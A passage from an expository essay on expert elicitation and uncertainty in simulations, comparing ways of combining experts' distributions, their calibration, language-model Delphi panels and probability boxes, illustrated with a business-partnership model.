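| Classical model | None required | Average weighted by test results |

O'Hagan objects that averaging experts' distributions produces one that nobody believes. A SHELF distribution at least represents the beliefs of an imaginary observer, as best the experts can judge them. Defenders of averaging reply that an analyst can test a formula on questions with known answers, which isn't possible with a negotiated consensus. I would not choose between the methods on either property alone.

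For a partnership, where good test questions are scarce, the discussion may be more useful than the formula because it shows why the experts disagree.

### Averaging probabilities or averaging percentiles

Suppose one expert says d lies between 0.1 and 0.3, another says it lies between 0.5 and 0.7, and we represent each opinion as a uniform distribution over its range.

The first rule averages the two experts' probabilities at every value, so half of the draws come from each expert's range and none from the gap between them. The mean is 0.40 and the standard deviation is 0.21. The second rule averages the experts' percentiles. The 5th percentiles, 0.11 and 0.51, average to 0.31, the medians to 0.40, and the 95th percentiles to 0.49. Averaging every percentile this way gives a uniform distribution from 0.3 to 0.5, although both experts had ruled out every value inside that range. The mean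 is still 0.40, but the standard deviation is only 0.06.

With r at 0.70, the partnership has worse than even odds of lasting five years if d exceeds about 0.43. All of the second expert's draws exceed that value, and none of the first's do. Averaging probabilities therefore gives worse than even odds in 50% of draws, which reflects the even split between the two experts. Averaging percentiles gives worse than even odds in 34% of draws, all with values of d that neither expert thinks possible.

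Cooke (2022), in *Averaging quantiles, variance shrinkage, and overconfidence*, explains the difference in terms of variance, the square of the standard deviation. When an analyst averages probabilities, the combined variance is the experts' average variance plus the variance of their means. In this example that is 0.0033 + 0.0400 = 0.0433, so nearly all of it comes from the disagreement. When the analyst averages percentiles, the distance between the experts' estimates does not affect the width of the combined range. If the second expert had said 0.12 to 0.32, the combined range would have been 0.11 to 0.31, exactly as wide as when the two experts contradict each other.

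Cooke then tested both rules on 49 studies that included questions with known answers. A rule failed in a study if the answers fitted its combined distributions so badly that a mismatch at least that large would occur by chance less than 5% of the time. Averaging percentiles failed in 28 studies, and averaging probabilities failed in two.

There are still good reasons to average experts' percentiles rather than their probabilities. *Combining Predictive Distributions* (2011) proves that if each expert's uncertainty is about right, averaging their probabilities produces a range that is too wide. Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and Winkler (2013), in *Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?*, found that averaged percentiles did better on professional forecasts of US economic growth and inflation, including where the averaged probabilities were already overconfident. Economic forecasters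 work largely from the same published figures, so much of their disagreement may be individual error, which averaging cancels. Cooke himself recommends averaging percentiles for interpolation. If experts have described how far a pollutant spreads at 10 and 20 kilometres from its source, averaging percentiles gives a sensible distribution for 15 kilometres, while averaging probabilities can give one wider than at 20.

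The better rule may even differ between parts of one distribution. Using forecasts of Covid deaths, Yu, Taylor and Meng found in *Quantile-adaptive probabilistic forecast combining* that one rule could work better in the tails and the other in the middle. They propose a method that moves gradually between the two.

For the two partnership experts, averaging probabilities is safer, because they disagree too much for the difference to be noise and neither supports a value in the middle. Running the simulation once for each expert and reporting 0% and 100% alongside the 50% would be better still. Readers would then see that the result depends on which expert is right, and could ask what the experts disagree about.

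### Weights from questions with known answers

Averaging probabilities does not require equal weights. In the classical model, each expert gives 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles for a set of test questions, often about ten. These percentiles divide the possible answers to each question into four intervals, with probabilities of 0.05, 0.45, 0.45 and 0.05. The analyst counts how many true answers fall into each interval and measures the mismatch with

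D = 2N × Σ s ln(s/p)

Here N is the number of questions, s is the share of true answers that fall in an interval, p is the probability the interval should have, and the sum runs over all four intervals. An empty interval contributes zero. If the expert's percentiles are accurate, D approximately follows a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom. The expert's accuracy score is the probability, under that distribution, of a mismatch at least as large as the one observed.

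In an example with ten questions, expert A's four intervals contain 0, 5, 4 and 1 of the true answers, so nine of the ten lie between A's 5th and 95th percentiles. This gives a D of 1.5 and a score of 0.68. Expert B's counts are 3, 2, 2 and 3, so six answers lie outside B's 5th to 95th percentile ranges, when only about one should. This gives a D of 15.0 and a score of 0.0018.

An expert could avoid being wrong by giving very wide ranges. With ten questions, the accuracy score penalizes this only slightly, since an expert whose ranges contain all ten answers, five on each side of the median, still gets 0.55. The analyst therefore multiplies the accuracy score by an informativeness score, which measures how concentrated the expert's distributions are compared with a flat one. Doubling the informativeness score takes ranges roughly half as wide. Suppose B's informativeness is 2 and A's is 1.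 The product is then 0.0036 for B and 0.68 for A, so B gets about 0.5% of the total weight. Narrow ranges do not make up for inaccuracy, because the accuracy score changes much faster than the informativeness score.

Experts who score below a cut-off get no weight. The analyst tries different cut-offs and keeps the one that gives the combined distribution the best score on the test questions. This often removes good experts as well as bad ones, when the remaining experts already cover what they know. With a cut-off, experts maximise their long-run expected score only by stating what they really believe.

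If A is the expert who put d between 0.1 and 0.3, and B the one who said 0.5 to 0.7, the share of draws with poor odds falls from 50% to about 0.5%, so the result depends almost entirely on ten test questions. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019), in *Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation*, report that weights based on test scores usually beat equal weights on held-back test questions, but this helps only if experts who do well on the test also do well on the question that matters. In a study of antibiotic resistance, the test questions were close to the real ones because they asked for the same resistance rates in earlier years. For the partnership, an analyst might ask what share of two-owner firms closed in a given year. An accountant could answer that very well and still have little idea how often two particular owners make up after a quarrel.

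## How accurate experts' ranges are

When an accountant and a mediator each give a 90% range for how often business partners quarrel, the 90% is meaningful only if such ranges contain the true value about nine times in ten. Studies using Cooke's classical model provide much evidence on this, because they always include some questions with known answers. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) covers 49 panels held since 2006, with 530 experts and 580 test questions in total. For one question, experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef had tested positive for salmonella in 2016, and the answer was 200.

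Only 140 of the 530 experts passed the usual statistical test of calibration, according to *Classical Model Performance Measures and Combination*. A calibrated expert would have less than a 5% chance of doing as badly as any of the other 390 did. If all 530 had been calibrated, about 27 would have failed.

The test is also lenient. With ten questions, an expert can pass even if four of the true values fall outside the 90% ranges, as long as two are above their ranges and two below. In most panels, one or two experts passed, but the best expert's accuracy score was generally at least 10,000 times the worst expert's. According to an article in the magazine Resources, some experts' 90% ranges contain the truth less than 10% of the time, while others' are reliable.

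Older studies also found that people tend to make their ranges too narrow. Morgan's *Some Thoughts on Expert Elicitation* summarises 21 studies with more than 10,000 questions. In these studies, the truth generally fell outside people's ranges more often than the 2% of the time it should have. Physicists have made the same mistake with things they can measure. For more than two decades, the error bars on the recommended value for the speed of light excluded the value that physicists now consider best.

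### What narrow ranges do to the partnership

Suppose the expert on the partnership is overconfident and gives ranges half as wide around the same centres. The dispute chance d then runs from 0.2 to 0.4 and the repair chance r from 0.55 to 0.85. If nothing else changes, the share of draws in which the partnership has worse than even odds of lasting five years falls from 25.7% to 13.1%.

The original ranges allowed yearly chances of ending as high as 0.30. The narrow ranges stop at 0.18, which removes the worst draws. That limit is not far above 0.129, the point at which the odds fall below even.

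| | Original ranges | Halved ranges |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest five-year survival | 16.8% | 37.1% |
| Highest five-year survival | 100% | 85.9% |
| Mean five-year survival | 65.5% | 63.1% |
| Draws with worse than even odds | 25.7% | 13.1% |

The mean hardly changes, so someone looking only at the mean would miss the problem. If the original distributions were right, the halved range for d would contain the true value half the time, and both halved ranges would contain their true values only a quarter of the time, but the simulation's output would not show this.

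Overconfidence, which makes experts' ranges too narrow, can make a partnership look safer or riskier, depending on where the ranges are centred. Here the centres give a yearly chance of ending of 0.09, below the 0.129 threshold for poor odds, so narrower ranges make the partnership look safer. If the centres had given 0.16, narrower ranges would have removed many of the good draws and raised the share with poor odds.

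An analyst who suspects that the experts were overconfident could widen their ranges, but would have to guess by how much. The original range for r already reaches 1, so the analyst could not extend it upwards.

### Getting experts to give wider ranges

A good interviewer can help an expert partly correct a range that is too narrow. Morgan gives the example of a colleague who says the drive to the airport takes 45 minutes at most. When Morgan asks if it has ever taken longer, the colleague remembers a 60-minute drive that ended in a missed flight, and raises the maximum to 65.

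Nemet, Diaz Anadon and Verdolini (2016), in *Quantifying the Effects of Expert Selection and Elicitation Design on Experts' Confidence*, measured how interviews affected the width of experts' ranges across 16 elicitations. The 169 experts estimated what nuclear power, solar power, biofuels, bioelectricity and carbon capture would cost in 2030. The researchers defined the width of a range as the distance between its 10th and 90th percentiles, divided by the median. After adjusting for the technology and the expert's background, they found that ranges from face-to-face interviews were 33% wider than those from online or postal surveys. If an interview widened the partnership expert's halved ranges by a third, the benchmark figure would rise from 13.1% to 19.3%, about halfway back to 25.7%.

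Academics gave ranges about 12% wider than experts from private companies, and Europeans gave ranges about 12% narrower than Americans, although these differences varied by technology. Nemet and colleagues acknowledge that experts who agree to an interview may have a broader view to begin with. Testing this would require randomly assigning experts to interviews or surveys.

Briefings may also help. In a pilot study of technology forecasting, forecasters who were briefed on policy, economic and social factors gave wider ranges than those who received no help. Briefings could be useful for social systems too, where an expert on one part of a problem can easily forget the rest. An accountant asked about the partnership might think only of money until somebody mentions illness or a new baby.

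Nemet and colleagues compared estimates for 2030 that nobody could check at the time, so their comparison doesn't show whether wider ranges were more accurate. In *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, Meng, Way and colleagues (2021) tested experts' earlier energy forecasts, and simple models that extend past cost trends, against actual costs in 2019. Rupert Way says in CORDIS's *How reliable are forecasts of future energy technology costs* that the models' 5th to 95th percentile ranges were much more likely than the experts' to contain the actual cost. The models' medians were also closer for five of the six technologies.

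All the methods underestimated progress for almost every technology. In Nemet and colleagues' data, interviews had widened ranges mainly by lowering the best-case cost, so for energy they seem to have widened them in the right direction. The partnership has no long cost series to extrapolate, so an analyst has fewer alternatives to expert opinion.

### Testing performance weights

Because experts differ so much, it seems sensible to give the accurate ones more weight. Cooke and colleagues first compared single best estimates. Their baseline was the plain average of the experts' medians, which many people would use by default. Its errors were typically 1.46 times as large as those from an equally weighted combination of the experts' whole distributions, and 1.65 times as large as those from a performance-weighted combination, in which an expert's weight can vary by question.

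Cooke and colleagues describe the second result as a 65% reduction in error, but a fall from 1.65 to 1 is a 39% reduction. Equal weighting already reduces the error by 32%, so most of the benefit comes from combining whole distributions instead of averaging medians. On the beef question, the average of 48 experts' medians was 533, while both combined distributions had medians close to the true value of 200. A few very high guesses can pull up an average of medians without changing the median of a combined distribution much.

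The comparison also unfairly favors performance weights. The same test questions were used to set the weights and to score them, which is called in-sample scoring, so the method could benefit from quirks in those questions. Equal weights don't have this advantage because they don't depend on the answers.

Cooke and colleagues therefore also used cross-validation. They set the weights on about 80% of a panel's questions, scored the result on the rest, and repeated this for every possible split (45 splits for a panel with ten questions). The overall score is accuracy multiplied by informativeness. Performance weights scored higher in 42 of the 49 panels, and their score was 1.63 times as high on average. If the two methods were equally good, performance weights would score higher in that many panels less than once in five million times.

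This is strong evidence that the advantage isn't just an effect of in-sample scoring. But the advantage came from narrower distributions, not better calibration. On the held-back questions, the average accuracy score was 0.54 for equal weights and 0.43 for performance weights, where a perfectly calibrated source would average 0.50. Cooke and colleagues consider this a small loss of accuracy, worth accepting for much more informative distributions. That is true for many uses, but an analyst who mainly worries about missing a bad outcome has good reason to prefer equal weights.

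The weights can also be unstable. One panel of 20 experts on melting ice sheets answered 16 test questions, which gave 560 ways to hold back three for cross-validation. Eight experts received some weight in at least one split, and seven of them received all the weight in some splits and none in others. Cooke and colleagues accept that cross-validation supports the general method but does not validate any particular set of weights.

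Another objection is that differences between experts may be noise, because people get tired or happen to face questions that don't suit them. To test this, Cooke and colleagues shuffled the answers within each panel 1,000 times. In each shuffle, every artificial expert got one answer to each question from a randomly chosen real expert, with each real answer used once. If the differences were noise, the real panels should have looked like the shuffled ones. But in 20 of the 49 panels, the average accuracy score was higher than in 95% of the shuffled versions. Noise alone would produce two or three such panels. Cooke and colleagues estimate that noise may be enough to explain the differences in about a fifth of the panels.

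The shuffling test rules out noise that affects each answer separately, but it can't distinguish a lasting lack of skill from a bad day. An expert who is tired all afternoon may do badly on every question, and shuffling spreads those bad answers around the panel. Rejecting the noise explanation doesn't require rejecting the case for equal weights, though Cooke and colleagues argue that it does. Experts may differ in skill even though ten questions are too few to measure the differences well.

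Morgan generally prefers to show experts' distributions separately rather than combine them. He objects most strongly when the combined distribution goes into a non-linear model, and the partnership model is non-linear.

### Social and political questions

Most of Cooke's panels covered subjects such as volcanoes, infections and air safety. Three covered terrorism, geopolitics and political violence, and several judged whether grants had increased the number of children with health insurance. None looked at couples, teams or business partnerships.

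These results may not carry over to social and relational systems. Morgan's *Use (and abuse) of expert elicitation in support of decision making* (2014) warns that people can know a great deal about a topic without being able to predict it. It argues that the more an outcome depends on individual and social behaviour, the more one should ask whether anybody has the expertise to forecast it. It also says that elicitation should build on the best available research and is not a cheap replacement for it.

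UCLA Anderson Review's *Experts Struggle to Accurately Forecast Societal Change* reports that social scientists' predictions of how the Covid-19 pandemic would affect society were not much better than those of laypeople. Members of the public had expected psychologists and public health scientists to make the most accurate predictions. Grossmann, Hutcherson and Varnum (2023), who are psychologists themselves, say that policymakers would have been unwise to rely on social scientists to predict how people would react.

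In a fair comparison of political forecasts, superforecasters, who are amateurs with excellent forecasting records, beat professional analysts by 10%, a difference that was not statistically significant. IFP's *Can policymakers trust forecasters* traced the popular claim of a 30% lead to an unpublished study that used a better method to combine the amateurs' forecasts. The smaller lead still doesn't show that the professionals' expertise gave them an advantage.

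These comparisons measure how accurate forecasts are and give little evidence of how often the truth falls inside experts' ranges. Still, they make it hard to assume that experts on social questions are better calibrated than Cooke's panels. A mediator mostly meets partners who have already quarrelled and may never hear what happened to them afterwards, so has little chance to learn from mistakes. IFP points out that experts' explanations are also valuable, because people can use them to control a system. For example, a mediator may know how to prevent the next quarrel but not how likely it is.

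### The record on AI progress

AI progress depends on technical discoveries and on what companies decide to build. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of actual progress. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most, and AI experts underestimated it less. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and someone who read their "six months" as six to eighteen months would have done well.

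The table gives some of the forecasts. FrontierMath is a set of hard mathematics problems and LiveCodeBench Pro a set of programming problems.

| Quantity | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| METR time horizon at 80% success | Most forecasters: 3 hours by end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
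| Share of work tasks done with AI help | Most forecasters: 4% by end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Score on FrontierMath | Todd: 32% by end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro | Todd: 23% by end of 2026 | 53% by end of 2025 |

The largest error was in mathematics. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median estimate of about 2054 for when AI would solve an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one of those problems in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years. Todd had given this a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027. But most forecasters correctly predicted that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP and employment.

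Most of these figures are central estimates, so they show which way the forecasters erred but not whether their ranges were too narrow. Todd gave ranges for five forecasts. Three outcomes fell within their ranges or were on course to, and the other two forecasts were far too slow. This is weak evidence of overconfidence, because if these were 80% ranges and the questions were independent, a perfectly calibrated forecaster would still get three or fewer right about 26% of the time.

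The questions weren't independent either. Todd explains that in early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster progress since 2024 would continue, and that many of his forecasts assumed a pace halfway between the old and the new. A forecaster who assumed this would underestimate progress on nearly every question. Averaging experts helps when some guess too high and others too low, but here even a large panel would have kept most of the error. Because the questions were linked, the company leaders' better record is also less impressive than it looks. They have an interest in optimism, which would have made their forecasts less accurate if progress had slowed.

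### Language models in place of experts

Expert panels are also slow. A three-round Delphi study typically takes three to four months. In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) tested whether two leading language models of 2025, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, could do the same work in minutes. Each panel had five instances of one model, each told to answer as a different kind of expert, such as a malware analyst or a compliance officer. In the full procedure, the panel went through two Delphi rounds, and another instance wrote the anonymous summary.

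The first test used three cybersecurity benchmarks with public success rates for various AI agents. Lorenz and Fritz hid one rate at a time and asked a panel to estimate it from the others. The correlation between the estimated and true rates ranged from 0.87 to 0.95, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relation.

They then hid the descriptions of the agents and tasks. On a benchmark called Cybench, this reduced the correlation to around zero or below, so the models had been using the descriptions. On another, BountyBench, the correlation stayed at about 0.82 because the models could still infer a good deal from the remaining numbers. Taking the average for each type of task alone gave 0.79. The Cybench result is therefore the better evidence that the models know something about the subject.

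Lorenz and Fritz call the first test "calibration", but a high correlation doesn't show that experts' ranges contain the truth as often as they should. Estimates of 40%, 50% and 60% correlate perfectly with true rates of 10%, 20% and 30%, though each is 30 points too high. Most of the panels' estimates were close to the true rates, so they didn't have this problem. But a simulation also needs a measure of how far off each estimate might be, which close central estimates don't provide.

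To compare language models with people, Lorenz and Fritz repeated an elicitation by Murray and colleagues (2025), in which two panels of cybersecurity experts estimated the chance that someone with AI help would succeed in developing malware. The experts answered five times, assuming a more capable AI each time. The two human panels differed by 16.6 percentage points on average. GPT-5.1's estimates differed from the first panel's by 5.0 points, and Claude Opus 4.1's by 12.8.

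This shows that a model can give answers similar to experts', but not that those answers are right, because nobody knows the true chances. Since the human panels were 16.6 points apart, at least one was wrong by 8.3 points or more on average, and it could have been the one that GPT-5.1 agreed with. Models also learn from what experts write, so the two may share the same mistakes. For example, if a model had been asked in 2024 when AI would solve a famous open problem, agreement with the 1,000 researchers would not have been a reason to trust its answer.

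The five instances may also be less diverse than their job titles suggest. When Lorenz and Fritz replaced all five roles with identical superforecasters, the estimates moved by only 3.0 points for GPT-5.1 and 1.9 for Claude Opus 4.1. They conclude that the procedure matters more than the roles. The result could also mean that the panel is mostly one opinion repeated five times. If so, the spread of its answers would make a poor input distribution, because it would mainly reflect how consistent the model is.

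An analyst can put the same question to a model many times, leaving out a different piece of evidence each time, to see which piece changes the answer. An analyst can't do this with human experts, who can't forget what they have read. The technique is useful even if the model's answers need checking. Lorenz and Fritz present their method as a complement to human judgement and want it tested in other fields before it is widely used. They also cite a less favourable comparison by Mueller and colleagues (2024), in which AI and human ratings of future scenarios had a correlation of 0.64. The AI ratings were more extreme and more positive, and attempts to make the AI imitate specific experts failed.

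For the partnership, a model could produce ranges for d and r in seconds. Checking them would require records of how often similar partners quarrel and make up, and an analyst who had those records would have much less need for estimates from a model or a human expert.

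## Distributions that no evidence supports

A simulation needs a distribution for every uncertain input, even when nobody knows enough to supply one. In the partnership example, the analyst dealt with this by treating all values of d, the yearly chance of a dispute, between 0.1 and 0.5 as equally likely. The reasoning, which goes back to the mathematician Laplace, is that values should be treated as equally probable when there is no reason to think one more probable than another.

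### Why a uniform distribution is not neutral

A mediator might describe the same partnership by the time between serious disputes. A yearly chance of 0.5 means one dispute every 2 years on average, and a chance of 0.1 means one every 10 years, so "between 0.1 and 0.5" and "every 2 to 10 years" describe the same range. An analyst who hears the second version and follows Laplace will treat every gap from 2 to 10 years as equally likely.

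The two analysts now disagree about how likely it is that the partnership's dispute chance is below 0.2, which corresponds to gaps of more than 5 years. The first analyst gives this a probability of 25%, because the stretch from 0.1 to 0.2 is a quarter of the first range. The second gives it 62.5%, because gaps of more than 5 years take up five of the eight years in the second range. The mean of d is 0.30 for the first analyst and 0.20 for the second.

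A third analyst could make the logarithm of d uniform, so that a chance between 0.1 and 0.2 is as likely as one between 0.2 and 0.4. Doubling the chance halves the gap, so this analyst gets the same answer from either wording. In the table, the repair chance r stays uniform between 0.4 and 1.0.

| What is equally likely | Mean of d | Mean five-year survival | Draws with worse than even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
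| Every yearly chance | 0.30 | 65.5% | 25.7% |
| Every logarithm of the chance | 0.25 | 70.4% | 16.9% |
| Every gap between disputes | 0.20 | 75.1% | 9.4% |

The benchmark figure falls by almost two thirds without any new information. Using the logarithm doesn't show which distribution is right, because it only keeps the answer the same under this one change of wording. If the expert had given the chance of a year without a dispute, between 0.5 and 0.9, a uniform distribution on the logarithm of that number would have produced yet another answer.

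The analyst can ask which quantity the expert has observed. A mediator who remembers gaps between quarrels may be able to say whether gaps over 5 years are more common than shorter ones, and that answer would be evidence. If the expert can't say, the analyst has no grounds for preferring 25.7% to 9.4%.

### A network parameter in a model of emigration

Gürsoy and Badur (2021) simulated the emigration of skilled workers in *An Agent-Based Modelling Approach to Brain Drain*. Their model is agent-based, meaning it simulates each decision-maker individually, in this case 1,000 workers over 50 years. Each worker's yearly chance of leaving rises with the benefit of moving and the number of friends already abroad. Workers whose chance is below a fixed threshold don't try to leave.

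The network coefficient sets how much friends abroad matter. At the model's standard settings, a worker who would gain nothing by moving and has no friends abroad has a chance of 1.8%, below the 4% barrier. One friend abroad raises the chance to 5.1%, and the worker tries to leave. The coefficient therefore has a large effect, but it doesn't correspond to anything a survey could measure.

Gürsoy and Badur had only one real figure to fit, which was LinkedIn's figure that 86.9% of the alumni of 16 leading Turkish universities lived in Turkey. They ran the model 10,000 times, drawing the network coefficient, the barrier and a third parameter from ranges that they describe as guesswork. In 11 runs, exactly 869 of the 1,000 workers stayed in their home country, and they used the average parameter values from those runs as the standard settings.

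One figure can't determine three unknown numbers, because a strong network effect with a high barrier can produce as many emigrants as a weak effect with a low one. The average network coefficient in the 11 runs was 0.95. The guessed range was 0 to 2, so 11 random draws made without using the Turkish figure would also have averaged about 1.

To study uncertainty, Gürsoy and Badur then gave the coefficient a normal distribution with a mean of 0.95 and a standard deviation of 0.15, and removed values below 0.5 and above 1.40. They chose this coefficient because the model was fairly sensitive to it and because it represents something abstract, which made its value uncertain. They gave no evidence for the normal shape or for the 0.15. After 5,000 runs, the distribution of the number of workers who stayed at home had roughly the same shape as the coefficient's distribution.

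That resemblance is to be expected, because the relation between the coefficient and the number of stayers is close to a straight line, which turns a bell curve into another bell curve. In a separate test, the average number of stayers was 947 with a coefficient of 0.5, 870 with 1 and 778 with 1.5. A uniform input would have given a fairly flat result, and a standard deviation of 0.30 would have roughly doubled the part of the spread that comes from the coefficient. In its guidance on uncertainty, PBL, the Netherlands' environmental assessment agency, warns analysts that the shapes of input distributions are often educated guesses, so the precise shape of the output deserves little attention.

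The exercise shows that, in the model, stronger network effects lead to more emigration and moderate changes in the coefficient don't cause a sudden collapse. It can't show how probable any number of emigrants is. The separate test is more informative here because it involves no probabilities. Across the whole guessed range of the coefficient, from 0 to 2, the number of stayers fell from 976 to 691. Most of that spread is missing from the bell curve's results because about 95% of its draws lie between 0.65 and 1.25.

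Gürsoy and Badur call their model abstract and don't present it as a forecast for Turkey. They note the lack of public data on skilled emigrants and hope that others will replace the abstract variables with measurable ones, such as salaries and living costs.

### The case against invented distributions

Ferson, Ginzburg and Akçakaya, in *Whereof one cannot speak*, object that a uniform distribution contains more information than the expert gave. Infinitely many distributions fit a given minimum and maximum, and neither evidence nor argument favours the uniform one. An expert who says that d lies between 0.1 and 0.5 has not said that it has a 25% chance of being below 0.2.

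The usual defence relies on maximum entropy, a generalisation of Laplace's rule that picks the distribution that adds the least information to what is known. Its defenders claim only that this distribution is the best way to express ignorance, not that it exists in the world. Ferson and colleagues agree that it is the best single distribution for expressing ignorance, but deny that an analyst has to choose just one.

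The economist Robert Pindyck makes a harsher version of the objection, aimed at the models that governments use to estimate the social cost of carbon, the damage done by one extra ton of carbon dioxide. These models need a damage function, which says how much economic output is lost when temperatures rise. In one well-known model, warming of T degrees multiplies output by

1 / (1 + π₁T + π₂T²)

where π₁ and π₂ are parameters. Pindyck (2015), in *The Use and Misuse of Models for Climate Policy*, says that this function has no basis in theory or data. Replacing the square with a cube would be just as defensible, and would give much larger losses at high temperatures. Some modellers respond by drawing π₁ and π₂ from distributions, but those distributions are as arbitrary as the function. Pindyck thinks that a Monte Carlo simulation of this kind teaches us nothing.

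Even knowing an input's mean and variance may not be enough to determine the result. Pindyck took three plausible distributions for future warming with the same mean and variance, and found that they implied very different amounts worth paying to prevent it. The partnership shows the same effect on a smaller scale. Under the uniform distribution, d has a mean of 0.30 and a standard deviation of 0.115. Two other distributions with the same mean and standard deviation change the benchmark figure of 25.7%. Giving d a 75% chance of being 0.367 and a 25% chance of being 0.1 raises it to 30.9%, while a 75% chance of 0.233 and a 25% chance of 0.5 lowers it to 19.9%.

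*Possibilistic inferential models* (2025), a review of a rival approach to statistics, adds a more technical argument, a theorem on false confidence. Under this theorem, any method of turning data into a continuous probability distribution will regularly give high probability to some false statements. But some of these statements are of little practical interest. For example, if d is really 0.30, the uniform distribution gives a probability of 99.5% to the false statement that d differs from 0.30 by more than 0.001. No business plan would depend on a difference that small, so the theorem is a weaker reason for caution than the table of three uniform distributions.

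### The case for stating a probability anyway

Subjective Bayesians accept degrees of belief as probabilities. O'Hagan and Oakley (2004) argue that probability is the only logical way to represent uncertainty. Cooke (2014), in *Deep and shallow uncertainty in messaging climate change*, explains how choices can reveal such beliefs. Suppose a person can choose between two bets. One pays $10,000 if France wins the next World Cup and $100 otherwise, and the other pays the same amounts for the United States. A person who prefers the bet on France thinks a French win is more probable. If the person's preferences over many such bets are consistent, they determine a numerical probability for each event.

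Some experts say that a probability lies somewhere in an interval, such as 0.1 to 0.5 in Cooke's example, but refuse to say where. Cooke points out that the limits of the interval are themselves precise numbers, which such an expert ought to find equally hard to justify. When several experts give different intervals, the analyst also needs a way to tell good intervals from bad ones. Without one, any method of combining them is arbitrary.

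Cooke notes that bets can't measure a person's belief about something the person can easily bring about. Someone who bets that they'll clean the cellar next week will clean it if the prize is $1,000,000 instead of $10. This matters for relational systems because a partner with a large bet on the partnership's survival has a new reason to apologise after a quarrel. An analyst who wants to avoid changing the probability by asking about it can ask an outsider.

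A Bayesian doesn't have to treat the chosen curve as exact either. Oakley and O'Hagan (2007) criticise the usual practice of fitting one convenient curve to an expert's percentiles and ignoring the others that would fit. In an earlier paper, O'Hagan and Oakley included the imprecision of experts' statements in the analysis. Their method answers part of Ferson and colleagues' complaint, but the analyst must then decide how probable the various curves are.

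The other reply, from Metcalf and Stock (2017) in *Integrated Assessment Models and the Social Cost of Carbon*, is that in practice regulators can't avoid using a number. In 2006 the US agency responsible for fuel economy standards decided that the benefit of cutting carbon emissions was too uncertain to value, and left it out of its cost-benefit calculation, which amounted to valuing it at zero. An appeals court rejected the decision in 2008, saying that whatever the right value was, it was "certainly not zero".

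The official estimate that followed came from three models, each run on five economic scenarios with 10,000 random draws per scenario, or 150,000 runs. By 2016 the average estimate for emissions in 2020 was $42 a ton when future damage was discounted at 3% a year, $12 at 5% and $62 at 2.5%. The 150,000 runs don't help anyone choose among the three rates. Pindyck concludes that the discount rate largely determines the answer and that the elaborate model is almost a distraction.

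Pindyck would ask experts directly about catastrophes. As an illustration, he supposes a 20% chance that climate change cuts economic output by 10%, a 10% chance of a 30% loss and a 5% chance of a 50% loss. The social cost of carbon is then the present value of avoiding these losses, divided by the emission cuts needed to avoid them. These probabilities are also guesses, but their effect on the result is easy to see. The expected loss is 7.5% of output, and raising the chance of a 50% loss from 5% to 10% would increase it to 10%.

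Metcalf and Stock doubt that such a panel would be transparent or free of political pressure, especially if its members could not use climate-economy models. Pindyck's 2015 paper does allow the experts to base their opinions on those models, but political pressure remains a concern because governments tend to choose panels that balance opposing views.

Pindyck is right that a simulation doesn't turn invented numbers into evidence by drawing them many times. But Metcalf and Stock are also right that leaving a number out is itself a guess, and can be a worse one than writing a number down.

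### Intervals and probability boxes

The simplest alternative to a distribution is an interval, which gives only the limits of an input. The analyst looks for the lowest and highest results that any permitted combination of inputs can produce. For the partnership, these are survival chances of 16.8% and 100%. If the limits and the model are right, the true chance lies between them. But that range includes both a very fragile partnership and an unbreakable one, so it is of little use.

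Random sampling is a poor way to find such limits when there are many inputs. Suppose 100 independent inputs each lie between −1 and 1. Their sum can range from −100 to 100, but with uniform draws almost every run gives a total between −23 and 23. Pownuk, Kosheleva and Kreinovich use sums of this kind to prove that realistic random sampling of independent inputs can't recover the full interval. An analyst has to search for the extremes, which in simple models occur when every input is at one of its limits.

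A probability box uses partial knowledge about a distribution. Any distribution of d can be drawn as a curve, rising from 0 to 1, that shows the probability that d is no higher than each possible value. If we know only that d lies between 0.1 and 0.5, the curve could run anywhere in the rectangle between those limits. The uniform distribution is just one possibility, the rectangle's diagonal. Each further fact about d rules out part of the rectangle.

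Suppose the expert can also say that d is equally likely to be above or below 0.30. To keep the arithmetic short, assume r is still uniform and independent of d. The analyst then calculates the bounds in three steps.

1. Divide the probability into two halves. In one half d lies between 0.1 and 0.3, and in the other between 0.3 and 0.5.
2. Find the share of draws with worse than even odds at the ends of each interval. It is 0% when d is 0.1, 28.1% when d is 0.3 and 56.9% when d is 0.5.
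3. Average the two lowest shares, 0% and 28.1%, and the two highest, 28.1% and 56.9%. The benchmark figure lies between 14.0% and 42.5%.

Other kinds of knowledge need finer slices of probability, but the procedure is the same. The table shows how much each fact is worth.

| Known about d, besides its range | Bounds on the benchmark figure |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% to 56.9% |
| Its mean is 0.30 | 5.1% to 49.2% |
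| Its distribution has a single peak, at 0.30 | 6.6% to 44.9% |
| Its median is 0.30 | 14.0% to 42.5% |
| Its distribution is uniform | 25.7% |

Most of the precision of 25.7% therefore comes from the assumed shape. The bounds can also be wider than necessary. Ferson and colleagues warn that a box can contain curves that are inconsistent with the facts used to draw it. For example, the box for a mean of 0.30 contains many curves with other means. Including only distributions with a mean of 0.30 narrows the bounds to 16.9% and 30.9%.

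The loss of precision can be just as large in a published model. *Probability Bound Analysis for Dependence Uncertainty in Risk and Decision Models* (Iskandar, 2026) compares the two approaches for inspectors deciding how many imported animals to test for disease. The analysis used only a minimum, a median and a maximum for the infection rate, and a minimum of 5 million, a mean of 10 million and a maximum of 20 million for the cost of an outbreak. The median loss was 1.43 million when each was given a single invented curve and all inputs were treated as independent. With probability boxes, the median loss was between 0.31 and 2.91 million, and the chance of losing more than 3 million was between 0% and 47.7%.

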